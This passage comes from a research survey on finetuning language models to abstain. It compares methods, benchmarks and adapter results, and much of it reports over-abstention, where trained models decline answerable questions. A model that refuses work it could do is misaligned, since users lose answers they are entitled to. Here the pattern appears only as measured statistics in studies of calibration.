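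A dynamic conflict arises because the model's knowledge changes during finetuning while the training targets stay fixed. For example, a model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" might at first say one. That is wrong, so the question is given the target "I don't know". If, after some training, the model would correctly say three, the target now teaches it to abstain on a question it can answer.

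Zhu and colleagues tested this by finetuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They used only questions that the model already answered correctly and with high certainty. After finetuning, the model gave the right option a higher probability on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. This shows that the labels go out of date, but the 69% figure overstates the problem because it counts rises such as 0.1 to 0.2, which still leave the model wrong.

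### CRaFT's remedies and results

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, removes training examples that are likely to cause either conflict. It measures the model's certainty as well as its correctness. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability p of the right option, and certainty is the sum of p log p over the four options. That sum is 0 when one option has all the probability and −log 4 when all four are equally likely. For open questions, the model answers each one ten times. Correctness is the share of right answers, and certainty is the average similarity between the answers.

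The selection has two steps:

1. The developer finetunes a copy of the model on questions that it answers correctly and with high certainty, then measures correctness again. Unknown questions on which correctness rose or stayed the same leave the dataset, because the model may learn to answer them during training.
2. From what remains, the developer keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, and finetunes the original model on these.

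The certainty filter would probably remove the Rockford question, since the model is likely to be confident in its wrong answer. Removing it avoids the static conflict but leaves few training examples of abstaining on confident errors, which are the errors most likely to mislead a user.

Zhu and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For MMLU, they trained LoRA adapters (rank 64, α = 16, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴) on 5,000 questions. For TriviaQA, they trained all the weights on 10,000 questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3 on held-out questions from both datasets, with the abstention rate calculated as the remainder.

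| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU (LoRA): correct | Wrong | Abstained | TriviaQA (full finetuning): correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary prompt | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Base model, prompt invites "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Finetuned on reference answers only | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0% | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |
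| Standard recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

On MMLU, the CRaFT adapter abstained slightly more often than the prompted base model, but it gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. If training did not change the answers themselves, about 63% of the adapter's abstentions were on questions the base model got wrong, compared with 49% for the prompted model and an expected 33% for random abstention. The adapter therefore seems to have learned something about which questions to decline that prompting alone did not bring out.

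It is less clear that CRaFT fixes over-abstention. Across both models and four test sets, two of them outside the training distribution, it gave fewer correct answers than the standard recipe in seven of eight comparisons. On MMLU with Llama 3, it abstained on an extra 22.6% of questions, and nearly half of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. CRaFT did improve the trade-off between correct and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues score a model by its share of correct answers minus a penalty for wrong ones, with the penalty per wrong answer set to the base model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. This ratio is about 2 for Llama 3 on MMLU, where CRaFT scores 34.0 and the standard recipe 20.4. CRaFT would lose its lead there if the penalty per wrong answer were below about 0.9. In the other three comparisons on the training datasets, it led by 1.2 to 3.6 points.

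Testing CRaFT's two filters separately gives mixed support for the explanation of over-abstention. On MMLU with Llama 3, either filter alone beat the standard recipe. On TriviaQA, the certainty filter alone scored 12.8, well below the standard recipe's 18.8, although the explanation predicts that removing static conflicts should help.

### Rewarding confidence that matches agreement

An and Xu's method labels each sampled answer separately, whereas the standard recipe gives each question one label, however much the model's answers vary. The model answers a question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second, smaller model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. The method rewards "sure" for answers in groups of at least five and "unsure" for the rest. An "unsure" counts as an abstention. When asked to name Coca-Cola's juice brand, the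 trained model answered correctly in six of ten samples, and marked those "sure" and the other four "unsure".

The confidence reward doesn't depend on the reference answer, so the model could earn it by always giving varied wrong answers and marking them "unsure". When An and Xu used this reward without a separate accuracy reward, the model abstained on almost everything. Their final version gives the accuracy reward four times the weight of the confidence reward. They train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled response's reward with the average for its group.

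An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ParaRel questions. They again list no adapter settings and do not compare adapters with full finetuning. On ParaRel, R-Tuning was better at abstaining, with an abstention F1 of 79.6 for Llama and 86.4 for Qwen, against 67.1 and 72.9 for the confidence reward. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which has no category for previously wrong questions that the trained model answers correctly. The confidence reward was much better at answering, raising Qwen's accuracy from 44.1% to 51.9%, while R-Tuning lowered it to 31.8%.

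Much of the benefit on ParaRel therefore came from the accuracy reward, which made the model better at answering. When An and Xu prompted the untrained Qwen model to state whether it was sure, its combined F1 for answering and abstaining was 80.2, higher than the 76.6 it reached with the confidence reward. The evidence for their method comes mostly from datasets that the model was not trained on. The method also takes more compute to run, because the model writes out an answer even when it abstains, and responses took three to four times as long as ordinary ones.

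### Labels from the model's internal representations

An, Lou and colleagues kept supervised finetuning and changed how they chose the labels. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly. If h is the vector of activations at the last token of the question, in the final layer, the probe computes

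w · h + b,

where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive value predicts a correct answer and a negative value a wrong one. Dividing by the length of w gives the distance between h and the boundary where the prediction switches.

The probe was little better than chance on the tenth of questions closest to this boundary, where the probability that it ranked a random known question above a random unknown one was below 0.6 (guessing would give 0.5). An and colleagues call this region the grey zone. Their method, GeoDe, applies the probe to the remaining TriviaQA training questions and keeps the quarter farthest from the boundary, about 19,000 questions. It keeps the reference answers for questions on the positive side and uses "I don't know" as the answer for those on the negative side.

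Discarding the grey zone brought a modest but consistent gain on held-out TriviaQA questions. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, F1 for answering rose from 77.3 with R-Tuning to 80.9, and F1 for abstaining rose from 71.6 to 73.7. For Qwen3-8B, answering rose from 75.8 to 77.7 and abstaining from 74.3 to 77.4. The Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also improved on the combined score. *Purging the Gray Zone* doesn't state whether the training changed adapters or all weights, and it doesn't compare the two.

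Results from training on different subsets of the questions support this explanation. Training Qwen3-8B on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary gave a combined score of 77.6, against 74.6 for a quarter from the middle and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. Much of the gain doesn't require a probe. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times gave 76.2, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning. The fraction kept also matters, since keeping half the questions gave 75.6 and keeping an eighth gave 73.4. An and colleagues report these comparisons on the test sets, so the best setting may do slightly worse on new data.

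F1 scores don't directly show how many correct answers the model lost, but An and colleagues report this for a separate test in which the prompt included a passage containing the answer. With the version of GeoDe that reads the activations after the model has answered, wrong answers fell from 28.8% to 9.2% and correct answers from 71.2% to 55.8%. R-Tuning left 11.8% wrong and 61.0% correct. As with CRaFT, part of the reduction in errors came from answering fewer questions.

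### Training at the point where the evidence becomes sufficient

All of these methods need labels that reflect what a particular model knows. Labelling is easier when the model has to answer from a supplied text, because whether the text contains the necessary facts doesn't depend on the model. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for this case in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, using questions that require combining two or more facts.

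Each of the 2,400 questions comes with four versions of the supporting text. The first lacks relevant evidence, and the second has some but misses a fact needed for the answer. The third has just enough evidence, and the fourth adds further support or harmless extra material. The model should abstain on the first two and answer on the last two. As in a static conflict, training gives very similar prompts opposite targets, but here the reason is visible in the prompt, which either contains the facts needed for the answer or lacks them.

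Sato and colleagues trained the model on the right output for each version of a text and added penalties based on a score s, the log-probability of the start of the answer minus the log-probability of abstaining. They penalised the model when s was not clearly negative for an insufficient text, when s was not clearly positive once the text became sufficient, and when s dropped after the text gained extra support. Another penalty discouraged the model from abstaining on ordinary answerable questions.

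Sato and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter with rank 16 and α = 32 on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 400 steps. They compared the result with three other ways of training on the same questions. The first used only answerable examples. The second followed R-Tuning's original approach of labelling each example sure or unsure. The third followed SEAL, which trains the model to produce a special rejection token and also uses that token's probability when choosing the output. The "switches correctly" column gives the share of questions on which s first turned positive at the third text.

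| Training method | Switches correctly | Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable examples only | 0% | 77.8% | 0% | 0.660 |
| R-Tuning style | 41.2% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.544 |
| SEAL style | 78.1% | 10.1% | 23.6% | 0.590 |
| Evidence-sufficiency training | 80.7% | 9.5% | 23.4% | 0.584 |

Training on insufficient texts had a large effect, while how it was done mattered much less. The new method and the SEAL-style one differed by only 2.6 percentage points in switching, which is weak evidence that one is better, since each was trained only once. SEAL-style training was better at continuing to answer when the text gained extra material, at 90.4% against 71.9%. R-Tuning's question-level labels did clearly worse, mainly because the model often kept abstaining after the text became sufficient.

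Every model taught to abstain also declined almost a quarter of the questions it should have answered. It is hard to tell how much the adapter added to what the base model could already do, because Sato and colleagues did not test the base model with a prompt that allows it to abstain. The model trained only on answerable examples is a poor stand-in, since its training rewarded answering every time. They also report no full-finetuning run for comparison, and they relied on automatic checks of the data and the answers.

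### Abstaining without abstention training

In selective answering, a separate program withholds a model's doubtful answers, as Moon's outside threshold did, so the model doesn't have to learn to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with abstention training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three sets of factual questions.

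To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the threshold until the program answered the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model, then compared the error rates on the answered questions. At equal coverage c, they split the error rate into parts:

error rate = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the base model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D, the precision of abstention, is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the base model got wrong. In the earlier invented example, r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.61, A is 0 and D is 300/390. The formula gives 0.656 − 0.492 = 0.164, the same as 100 wrong answers out of 610.

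This split separates better answering from better abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied it to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, TruthRL's average D was 84.3%. Selective answering on the untrained model reached 59.5% when it measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens, and 84.6% when it used semantic entropy, which measures how widely several sampled answers vary in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average A of 5.1 percentage points.

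Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model only to answer correctly, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and left abstention to the outside program. They call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The table compares TAPS with TruthRL and UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, both of which train the model to abstain. It shows average error rates on answered questions, and coverage is the same for all three approaches within each row.

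| Abstention training | Error rate after abstention training | Untrained model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The R-Tuning result is the strongest evidence against the standard recipe. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model with an external confidence threshold made fewer errors than the model finetuned to say "I don't know". For factual questions like these, a developer with a good confidence estimate may be better off using a threshold than finetuning the model with that recipe.

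TruthRL is a stronger competitor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained it with three different rewards for abstaining. TAPS with a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS was slightly worse. However, TAPS let the developer choose how often the model answers. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

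TAPS removes the need for abstention training, but it still finetunes the model. Avoiding abstention training also creates other work. Semantic entropy requires several answers to every question, and a probe requires labelled questions and access to the model's activations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set each threshold to match a known coverage, but a developer must set it in advance. Moon's threshold failed when the calibration questions differed too much from the test questions. A finetuned model that says "I don't know" needs none of these extra steps when it runs, which may justify somewhat worse decisions about when to abstain in a small system.

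### What the studies show about adapters

The clear evidence on adapters comes from Zhu and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments and from Sato and colleagues. Both found that an adapter can greatly change how often a model declines to answer, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that an adapted model can learn to decline more selectively than a prompted base model. Neither study trained all the weights on the same task or varied the rank, so they don't show how low rank affects the results.

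The probes give some reason to think that low rank is not a serious obstacle, even though abstention depends on knowledge of every subject. A probe computes one weighted sum of the activations, which predicts whether the model will answer correctly well enough to be useful. A rank-1 adapter also computes a weighted sum of activations, so it could in principle detect such a signal and make "I don't know" more likely. The signal is weak in the grey zone, though, and a higher rank would help there only if the activations contained information that the probe missed.

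Zhu and colleagues' results don't establish that adapters preserve accuracy better than full finetuning, because the two methods were tested on different tasks. When Llama 3 was trained on reference answers alone, with no examples of abstention, accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points with LoRA and fell by 11.8 points with full finetuning. Since full finetuning lowered accuracy even without abstention examples, some of the accuracy lost on TriviaQA probably had nothing to do with learning to abstain. But the LoRA runs used multiple-choice questions, while the full-finetuning runs used open questions and twice as many examples. The difference between the methods could come from the task, because the ability to pick an option is easier to preserve than the ability to recall a name.

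A proper test would finetune two copies of a model on the same abstention data, one with an adapter and the other by updating all the weights, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. It would then compare their errors when both answer the same share of questions.

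## Does learned abstention carry over to new kinds of question?

Abstention training is of limited use unless it carries over to unfamiliar questions, because no developer can collect training examples of every kind. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and the survey by Wen and colleagues records both views. Zhang, Diao and colleagues, who developed R-Tuning, view abstention as a skill independent of the task. Their models abstained selectively on datasets left out of training, and very often on unanswerable questions. Feng, Shi and colleagues, however, found in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) that abstention tuning generalised poorly across subject areas and models.

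Poor results across models are weak evidence on whether the skill is general, because the right time to abstain depends on what each model knows. Poor results across subjects are a bigger problem for the R-Tuning view. One measure is the share a model declines of the questions it should decline, minus the share it declines of the questions it should answer. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, and it is called "separation" here. A model that declines the same share of both groups has a separation of zero, whether that share is 10% or 90%.

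In An and Xu's test of R-Tuning, separation was about 61 points on ParaRel, the training dataset. On TriviaQA it was at most about 49 points, because the model declined about half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Abstention carried over to TriviaQA, but the model was worse at judging when to abstain.

### Declining a topic and its neighbours

A simpler case is a rule about topics, where the right behaviour doesn't depend on what the model knows. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, made models decline questions about harmless topics, using 394 concepts from YAGO, a knowledge graph that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. A model that declines questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, a descendant of "rivers" in the graph, but still answer questions about oceans (a sibling) and water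 bodies in general (an ancestor). Vasisht and colleagues call this abstention, but it is closer to refusal, because the model is obeying a rule.

They finetuned LoRA adapters with rank 32 on all the linear layers except the attention key matrices. The training set for each concept had 1,920 examples, about a sixth of them abstentions. In one variant, they continued training with DPO. They compared the adapters with two kinds of prompt and with activation steering, which adds a "refusal" vector to the model's activations when a question resembles the forbidden topic. The table shows their average results over the four open models on which they tried every method. Separation here is the difference between the descendants column and the siblings and ancestors column.

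| Method | Declined: target concept | Declined: descendants | Declined: siblings and ancestors | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instruction only | 77.5% | 54.1% | 20.7% | 33.4 |
| Prompt with examples and reasoning | 92.2% | 71.9% | 33.0% | 38.9 |
| Activation steering | 87.2% | 60.7% | 13.6% | 47.1 |
| LoRA, supervised finetuning | 86.7% | 79.4% | 30.8% | 48.6 |
| LoRA, supervised finetuning then DPO | 63.1% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 31.2 |

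The supervised adapters carried the rule to descendants better than any other method, but they also declined almost a third of the neighbouring questions. They separated descendants from neighbours about as well as steering, which declined fewer of both. Vasisht and colleagues say that supervised finetuning offers the best trade-off, because the share of descendants it declined was closest to the share of neighbours it answered. This is a poor measure of a trade-off, since the two shares would be equal for a model that declined half of all questions at random.

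The adapters also had an advantage on descendants. Half of the questions they learned to decline were about descendants of the target, compared with a quarter of the related questions used for steering and none for the plain instruction. This may help explain why, with Llama 3.1 8B, prompting and steering worked less well on more distant descendants, while the finetuned models declined distant descendants at least as often as close ones.

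Combined topics, such as dumping plastics in rivers, were harder for the adapters. After supervised finetuning, the models declined about 90% of questions about descendants of the combined topic, but also 52% of questions about its siblings and ancestors. They seem to have learned to avoid the general subject, but not that a question had to involve both parts.

### Rejecting off-topic requests

Some developers need the opposite rule, where a model answers a few kinds of request and rejects everything else. For example, a shop's chatbot might need to turn down requests for poems or computer code. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to do this with rank 16 and α = 16, usually on 2,048 requests to answer and 2,048 to reject. A system prompt stated the permitted tasks during training and testing.

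The table shows how often Mistral 7B Instruct rejected each type of request in two experiments. In the first, six kinds of classification and text generation were permitted, and the model was trained to reject mathematics and programming. In the second, mathematics and programming were permitted, and the model was trained to reject the other six kinds of task. The unseen requests were general question answering and everyday requests such as writing a recipe.

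| Method | Language tasks permitted: on-topic | Trained off-topic | Unseen off-topic | Maths and programming permitted: on-topic | Trained off-topic | Unseen off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| LoRA, supervised finetuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| LoRA, DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| LoRA, circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 16% | 100% | 96% |
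| Probe on the unchanged model | 19% | 100% | 91% | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Supervised finetuning worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request it had covered and much less well on others. When the permitted tasks were language tasks, it lowered rejection of unseen requests from 42% to 28%, although the system prompt told the model to reject them. The adapter had learned from the examples which requests to reject, and this partly replaced the more general rule in the prompt.

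Circuit breakers used the same rank and did much better, so low rank doesn't explain the failure. The circuit-breaker method trains the adapter to leave activations for permitted requests unchanged and to make those for off-topic requests orthogonal to their original direction. This disrupts the model's output, which counts as a rejection even though it isn't a polite refusal. The probe also did well, which suggests that the unchanged model's activations already distinguished on-topic from off-topic requests. Supervised finetuning made little use of that distinction beyond the training examples.

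Adding more kinds of off-topic request to the training data helped supervised finetuning considerably, but most methods needed only about 128 examples in total. Yunis and colleagues also found that DPO improved steadily as rank rose, while circuit breakers did best at an intermediate rank. Their results for unseen requests come from only two categories and vary widely, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the gap between results on trained and unseen requests.

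### Abstain-R1: learning to spot a faulty question

Abstention on unanswerable questions also involves a rule, but the model has to notice what is wrong with a question instead of recognising its topic. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to abstain and explain the problem when a question lacks needed information, contradicts itself, assumes something false or asks for something unknowable.

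Abstain-R1 first underwent supervised finetuning of all its weights on 4,600 examples based on twelve of AbstentionBench's datasets, with responses written by DeepSeek-V3. It then trained for 100 steps with GRPO on SUM, a collection of mostly mathematical problems that pairs answerable questions with unanswerable versions. The description of the GRPO stage mentions no adapter, so Abstain-R1 is evidence about abstention training in general and not about LoRA.

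Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward in the second stage was:

- for an answerable question, 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know"
- for an unanswerable question, 0.3 for "I don't know", raised to 1 if the explanation was also correct, and 0 for anything else.

This reward doesn't teach a model to recognise its own ignorance. Suppose a question is unanswerable with probability u and, if it is answerable, the model would get it right with probability p. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average. Abstaining with a good explanation earns u − (1 − u), so it is the better choice only when

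u > (1 − u)(1 + p).

This never holds when u is below one half. A model should therefore guess when it assigns a probability near one to the question having an answer, even if it assigns a low probability to every possible answer.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on three benchmarks. Abstain-Test contains new questions from the datasets used for supervised finetuning and from SUM. Abstain-QA and SelfAware were not used in training. Abstain-QA is a multiple-choice test made up of PopQA, MMLU and questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. The table shows abstention rates before and after training.

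| Test | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% | −9.4 → 47.7 |
| Abstain-QA: PopQA | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% | 27.2 → 48.6 |
| Abstain-QA: MMLU | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% | 10.4 → 12.0 |
| Abstain-QA: Carnatic music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% | 4.3 → 6.6 |
| SelfAware | 82.3% → 91.4% | not reported | unknown |

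The large gain on Abstain-Test shows that the model learned the task, but the test used kinds of question it had seen in training. Prompting also produced most of the gain without any training. Given five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, the original model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and 23.2% of the answerable ones.

Learned abstention transferred unevenly to the unseen tests. Separation rose by 21 points on PopQA but by about two points on MMLU and Carnatic music. Of these tests, the music questions come closest to testing ignorance of an obscure subject, and the trained model abstained on the answerable ones almost as often as on the unanswerable ones. The SelfAware result could reflect better judgement or just more abstention, because Liang and colleagues report results only for its unanswerable questions.

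Accuracy on the answerable questions in Abstain-Test rose from 48.8% to 57.2% with training, and the paper concludes that training preserved performance on such questions. But a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% and abstained on only 0.5% of the answerable ones. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with training the same model only to answer.

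### When the test uses a different rule

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark, released in October 2026, that tests abstention-trained models on questions about the computer game Minecraft. It includes a searchable collection built from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, 700 questions that the collection can answer, and 300 about features documented only after that date. In the main test, a search program gives the model five passages, and the model may also use its own knowledge.

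The benchmark counts an abstention as correct only if the response states that the model lacks the information. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the older wiki never mentions this armour. Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and would therefore provide no points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because old information can't rule out that an item was added later.

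Three finetuned models, Abstain-R1 and two versions of Trust-Align, abstained correctly more often than the models they started from but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. The Trust-Align models were trained with preference optimisation to answer only from supplied documents and to abstain otherwise. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, a separation of 33 points between its abstention rates on the two kinds of question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, abstained correctly nearly as often with its reasoning mode off (87.7%) and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions, a separation of 66 points.

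Trust-Align's attempt rate is low partly because its training rule differs from the test's. When the passages lack an answer that the model happens to know, the model should abstain under Trust-Align's rule but answer under DeclineCraft's. This difference can account for only a small part of the loss, though, because for 91% of the answerable questions, the search program returned the passage from which the question was written. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 56% of the answerable questions, so for at least 47% of them, it abstained even though that passage was in the prompt. Some passages may have been hard for a small model to use, but a model applying its training rule well would have answered many more questions.

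Abstain-R1's training conflicts with the test in a different way. For questions with false assumptions, it was trained to say "I don't know" and then identify the false assumption. On DeclineCraft, saying "I don't know" and adding that copper horse armour doesn't exist counts as a premise denial, so behaviour that earned full reward in training can be an error here. Abstain-R1 is also hard to compare with its starting model because it used its own prompt template. Some of its higher abstention rate may come from the prompt, as the results with worked examples suggest.

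### The phrase, the rule or an estimate of knowledge

Abstention training could affect how a model handles a new kind of question in any of three ways. The model might only become more likely to say "I don't know". It might learn to abstain when it sees a particular feature in the prompt, such as a forbidden topic or a missing number. Or it might learn to abstain based on an estimate of its own knowledge, which is what R-Tuning means by describing abstention as a general skill.

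Models carry over the abstention phrase more reliably than the rules for when to use it. R-Tuning on TriviaQA, Abstain-R1 on Carnatic music and Trust-Align on Minecraft all show models abstaining readily in unfamiliar settings, but many of these abstentions are misplaced. The rules transfer to some extent, as the knowledge-graph results and Abstain-R1's gain on PopQA show, but models can apply them too broadly or only to the kinds of example used in training. How broadly a model applies a rule seems to depend more on the variety of the examples and the training objective than on whether an adapter is used, since different objectives gave very different results at the same rank.

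There is only weak evidence that models carry an estimate of their own knowledge over to new kinds of question. Most of these tests label questions as answerable or forbidden without checking whether the model can answer them, so a model could do well by following visible cues. Such cues had a large effect in DeclineCraft. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, correct abstention averaged 17.1% when the prompt contained only the question and 56.4% when it also contained passages that lacked the answer, although the models lacked the answer in both cases. These were mostly general-purpose models, however, and abstention training might still teach a model to use the information about its own accuracy that probes have found in its activations.

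An experiment could separate these three explanations by changing what a model knows without changing the questions. Researchers would finetune a model on biographies of several hundred invented people, half of which omit the birthplace. They would then train an abstention adapter on ordinary trivia, using this model's own answers to label the questions, and ask where each invented person was born. The model would have seen every name, and none of the questions would be faulty. A model that had learned only the abstention phrase would abstain equally often on both halves, and one that had learned to look for faulty questions would answer both. Only a model using an estimate of its own knowledge would answer for the people whose birthplace it had seen and abstain for the rest.

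Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Training an adapter with the "I don't know" labels assigned at random would show how much abstention comes from training on the phrase alone. Testing the model before abstention training, with a prompt inviting it to abstain, would show how well it could already do so. Repeating the experiment at several ranks and with full finetuning would show whether a low-rank update limits what the model learns about its own knowledge.

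## How much do the results depend on the base model and on quantisation?

Most of the experiments on learned abstention trained only one or two models, so it is hard to tell whether the same data would have the same effect on other models. In 2024, Wolfe and colleagues finetuned four models on the same questions, and abstention rose sharply in two and fell sharply in the other two.

### One training set, four models

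The training set was QASPER, which pairs questions with the scientific papers they are about. Some questions have no answer in the paper, so the model should abstain, but these labels don't depend on what any particular model knows. Wolfe and colleagues trained on all 2,593 questions for one epoch. For the three open models, all from 2023, they used QLoRA at rank 32 on the linear layers. They finetuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's interface, so its result may not involve an adapter.

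The abstention test used answerable questions from QASPER's test set with the source paper removed, so the right response was always to abstain. A separate F1 score on the complete test set measured answer quality.

| Model | Abstained without the paper: before training | After | Answer F1: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93% | 53% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
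| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 2% | 65% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 99% | 0.11 | 0.47 |

All four models got better at answering. Wen and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with this study, summarise the abstention result by saying that weaker models tend to gain more. They don't mention that the two stronger models got worse at abstaining, by 40 and 32 percentage points. This matters to a developer whose model already abstains well, because the same training could make it worse.

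The lower a model's F1 before training, the more its abstention rose, and this held across all four models. The pattern is not well established, though, because four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and the study reports only one result for each.

F1 before training is also a doubtful measure of a model's weakness. If it counts the words a response shares with a short reference answer, as is usual for such questions, a chat model that gives long answers will score badly even when it is right. After training, Llama-2 and Mistral had similar F1 scores (0.47 and 0.52), yet one abstained on 99% of the questions without a paper and the other on 38%. The ability to answer questions about science is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

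Every question in the abstention test called for abstention, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. Llama-2's F1 of 0.47 shows that it still answered many questions when it had the paper, but it doesn't show how many answerable questions the model declined. Removing the whole paper also makes it easy for the model to detect that information is missing. The texts that Sato and colleagues used are a harder test because they could lack just a single fact.

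Wolfe and colleagues ran the open models in four bits both before and after training, so quantisation can't account for the changes. But they didn't compare these runs with full finetuning or a 16-bit run, so the effects of low rank and quantisation are unknown.

They also concluded that finetuning did not reduce the models' general usefulness. Their evidence came from three other Llama-2 adapters, each trained on one task: deciding whether two names and addresses belonged to the same person, checking claims about the climate, or summarising conversations between doctors and patients. Each adapter usually did slightly better than the original model on the tasks it was not trained on. For example, the fact-checking adapter reached 85% accuracy at matching names and addresses, against 77% for the original model.

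The adapter trained on QASPER was not among these, so the results don't show whether the model that learned to abstain kept its other abilities. A loss would also have been hard to detect on these tasks. The untrained Llama-2 labelled only about 25% of the climate claims correctly, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random.

### Why the models might differ

A model that never abstains can only improve on such a test, but GPT-3.5 already abstained 93% of the time before training and had little room to improve. This does not explain why it got worse. After training, the four models' abstention rates ranged from 38% to 99%, and the two that had abstained least before training abstained most. This suggests that training did not simply pull every model towards one abstention rate set by the data.

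Earlier instruction training may explain the losses. Developers teach their models to abstain to different degrees, and the gap between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B on AbstentionBench showed that this can matter a great deal. If GPT-3.5 and Mistral had already learned to abstain, further training mostly on answered questions could have made them abstain less. Wolfe and colleagues suggest something similar, describing an "overconfidence" effect in the models that answer best. This doesn't explain why Llama-2 went from 0% to 99% with the same questions.

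The answer format may explain that rise. Before training, the models received only a bare instruction, and a chat model can respond to a missing paper in many ways. Training on QASPER showed them how to reply when a question has no answer. A rate of exactly 0% is surprising for a chat model and may partly reflect which replies counted as abstentions.

Other experiments show that the evaluation format can greatly change how often a model abstains, without any training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is "unknown". Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" on 0.6% of these questions when they scored each option separately by its probability as a continuation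 of the question, and on 47.8% of the same questions when they listed the options and scored the letters.

Models given an option to abstain can also choose it for questions they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown", then removed that option and asked again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't answer, they could answer about a third of these questions. The models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the questions being unanswerable.

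Format and earlier training probably both contributed to Wolfe and colleagues' results. We can't tell from their data how much each contributed, because they don't report testing the unfinetuned models with a prompt that specified how to abstain.

### Newer models with adapters trained to answer

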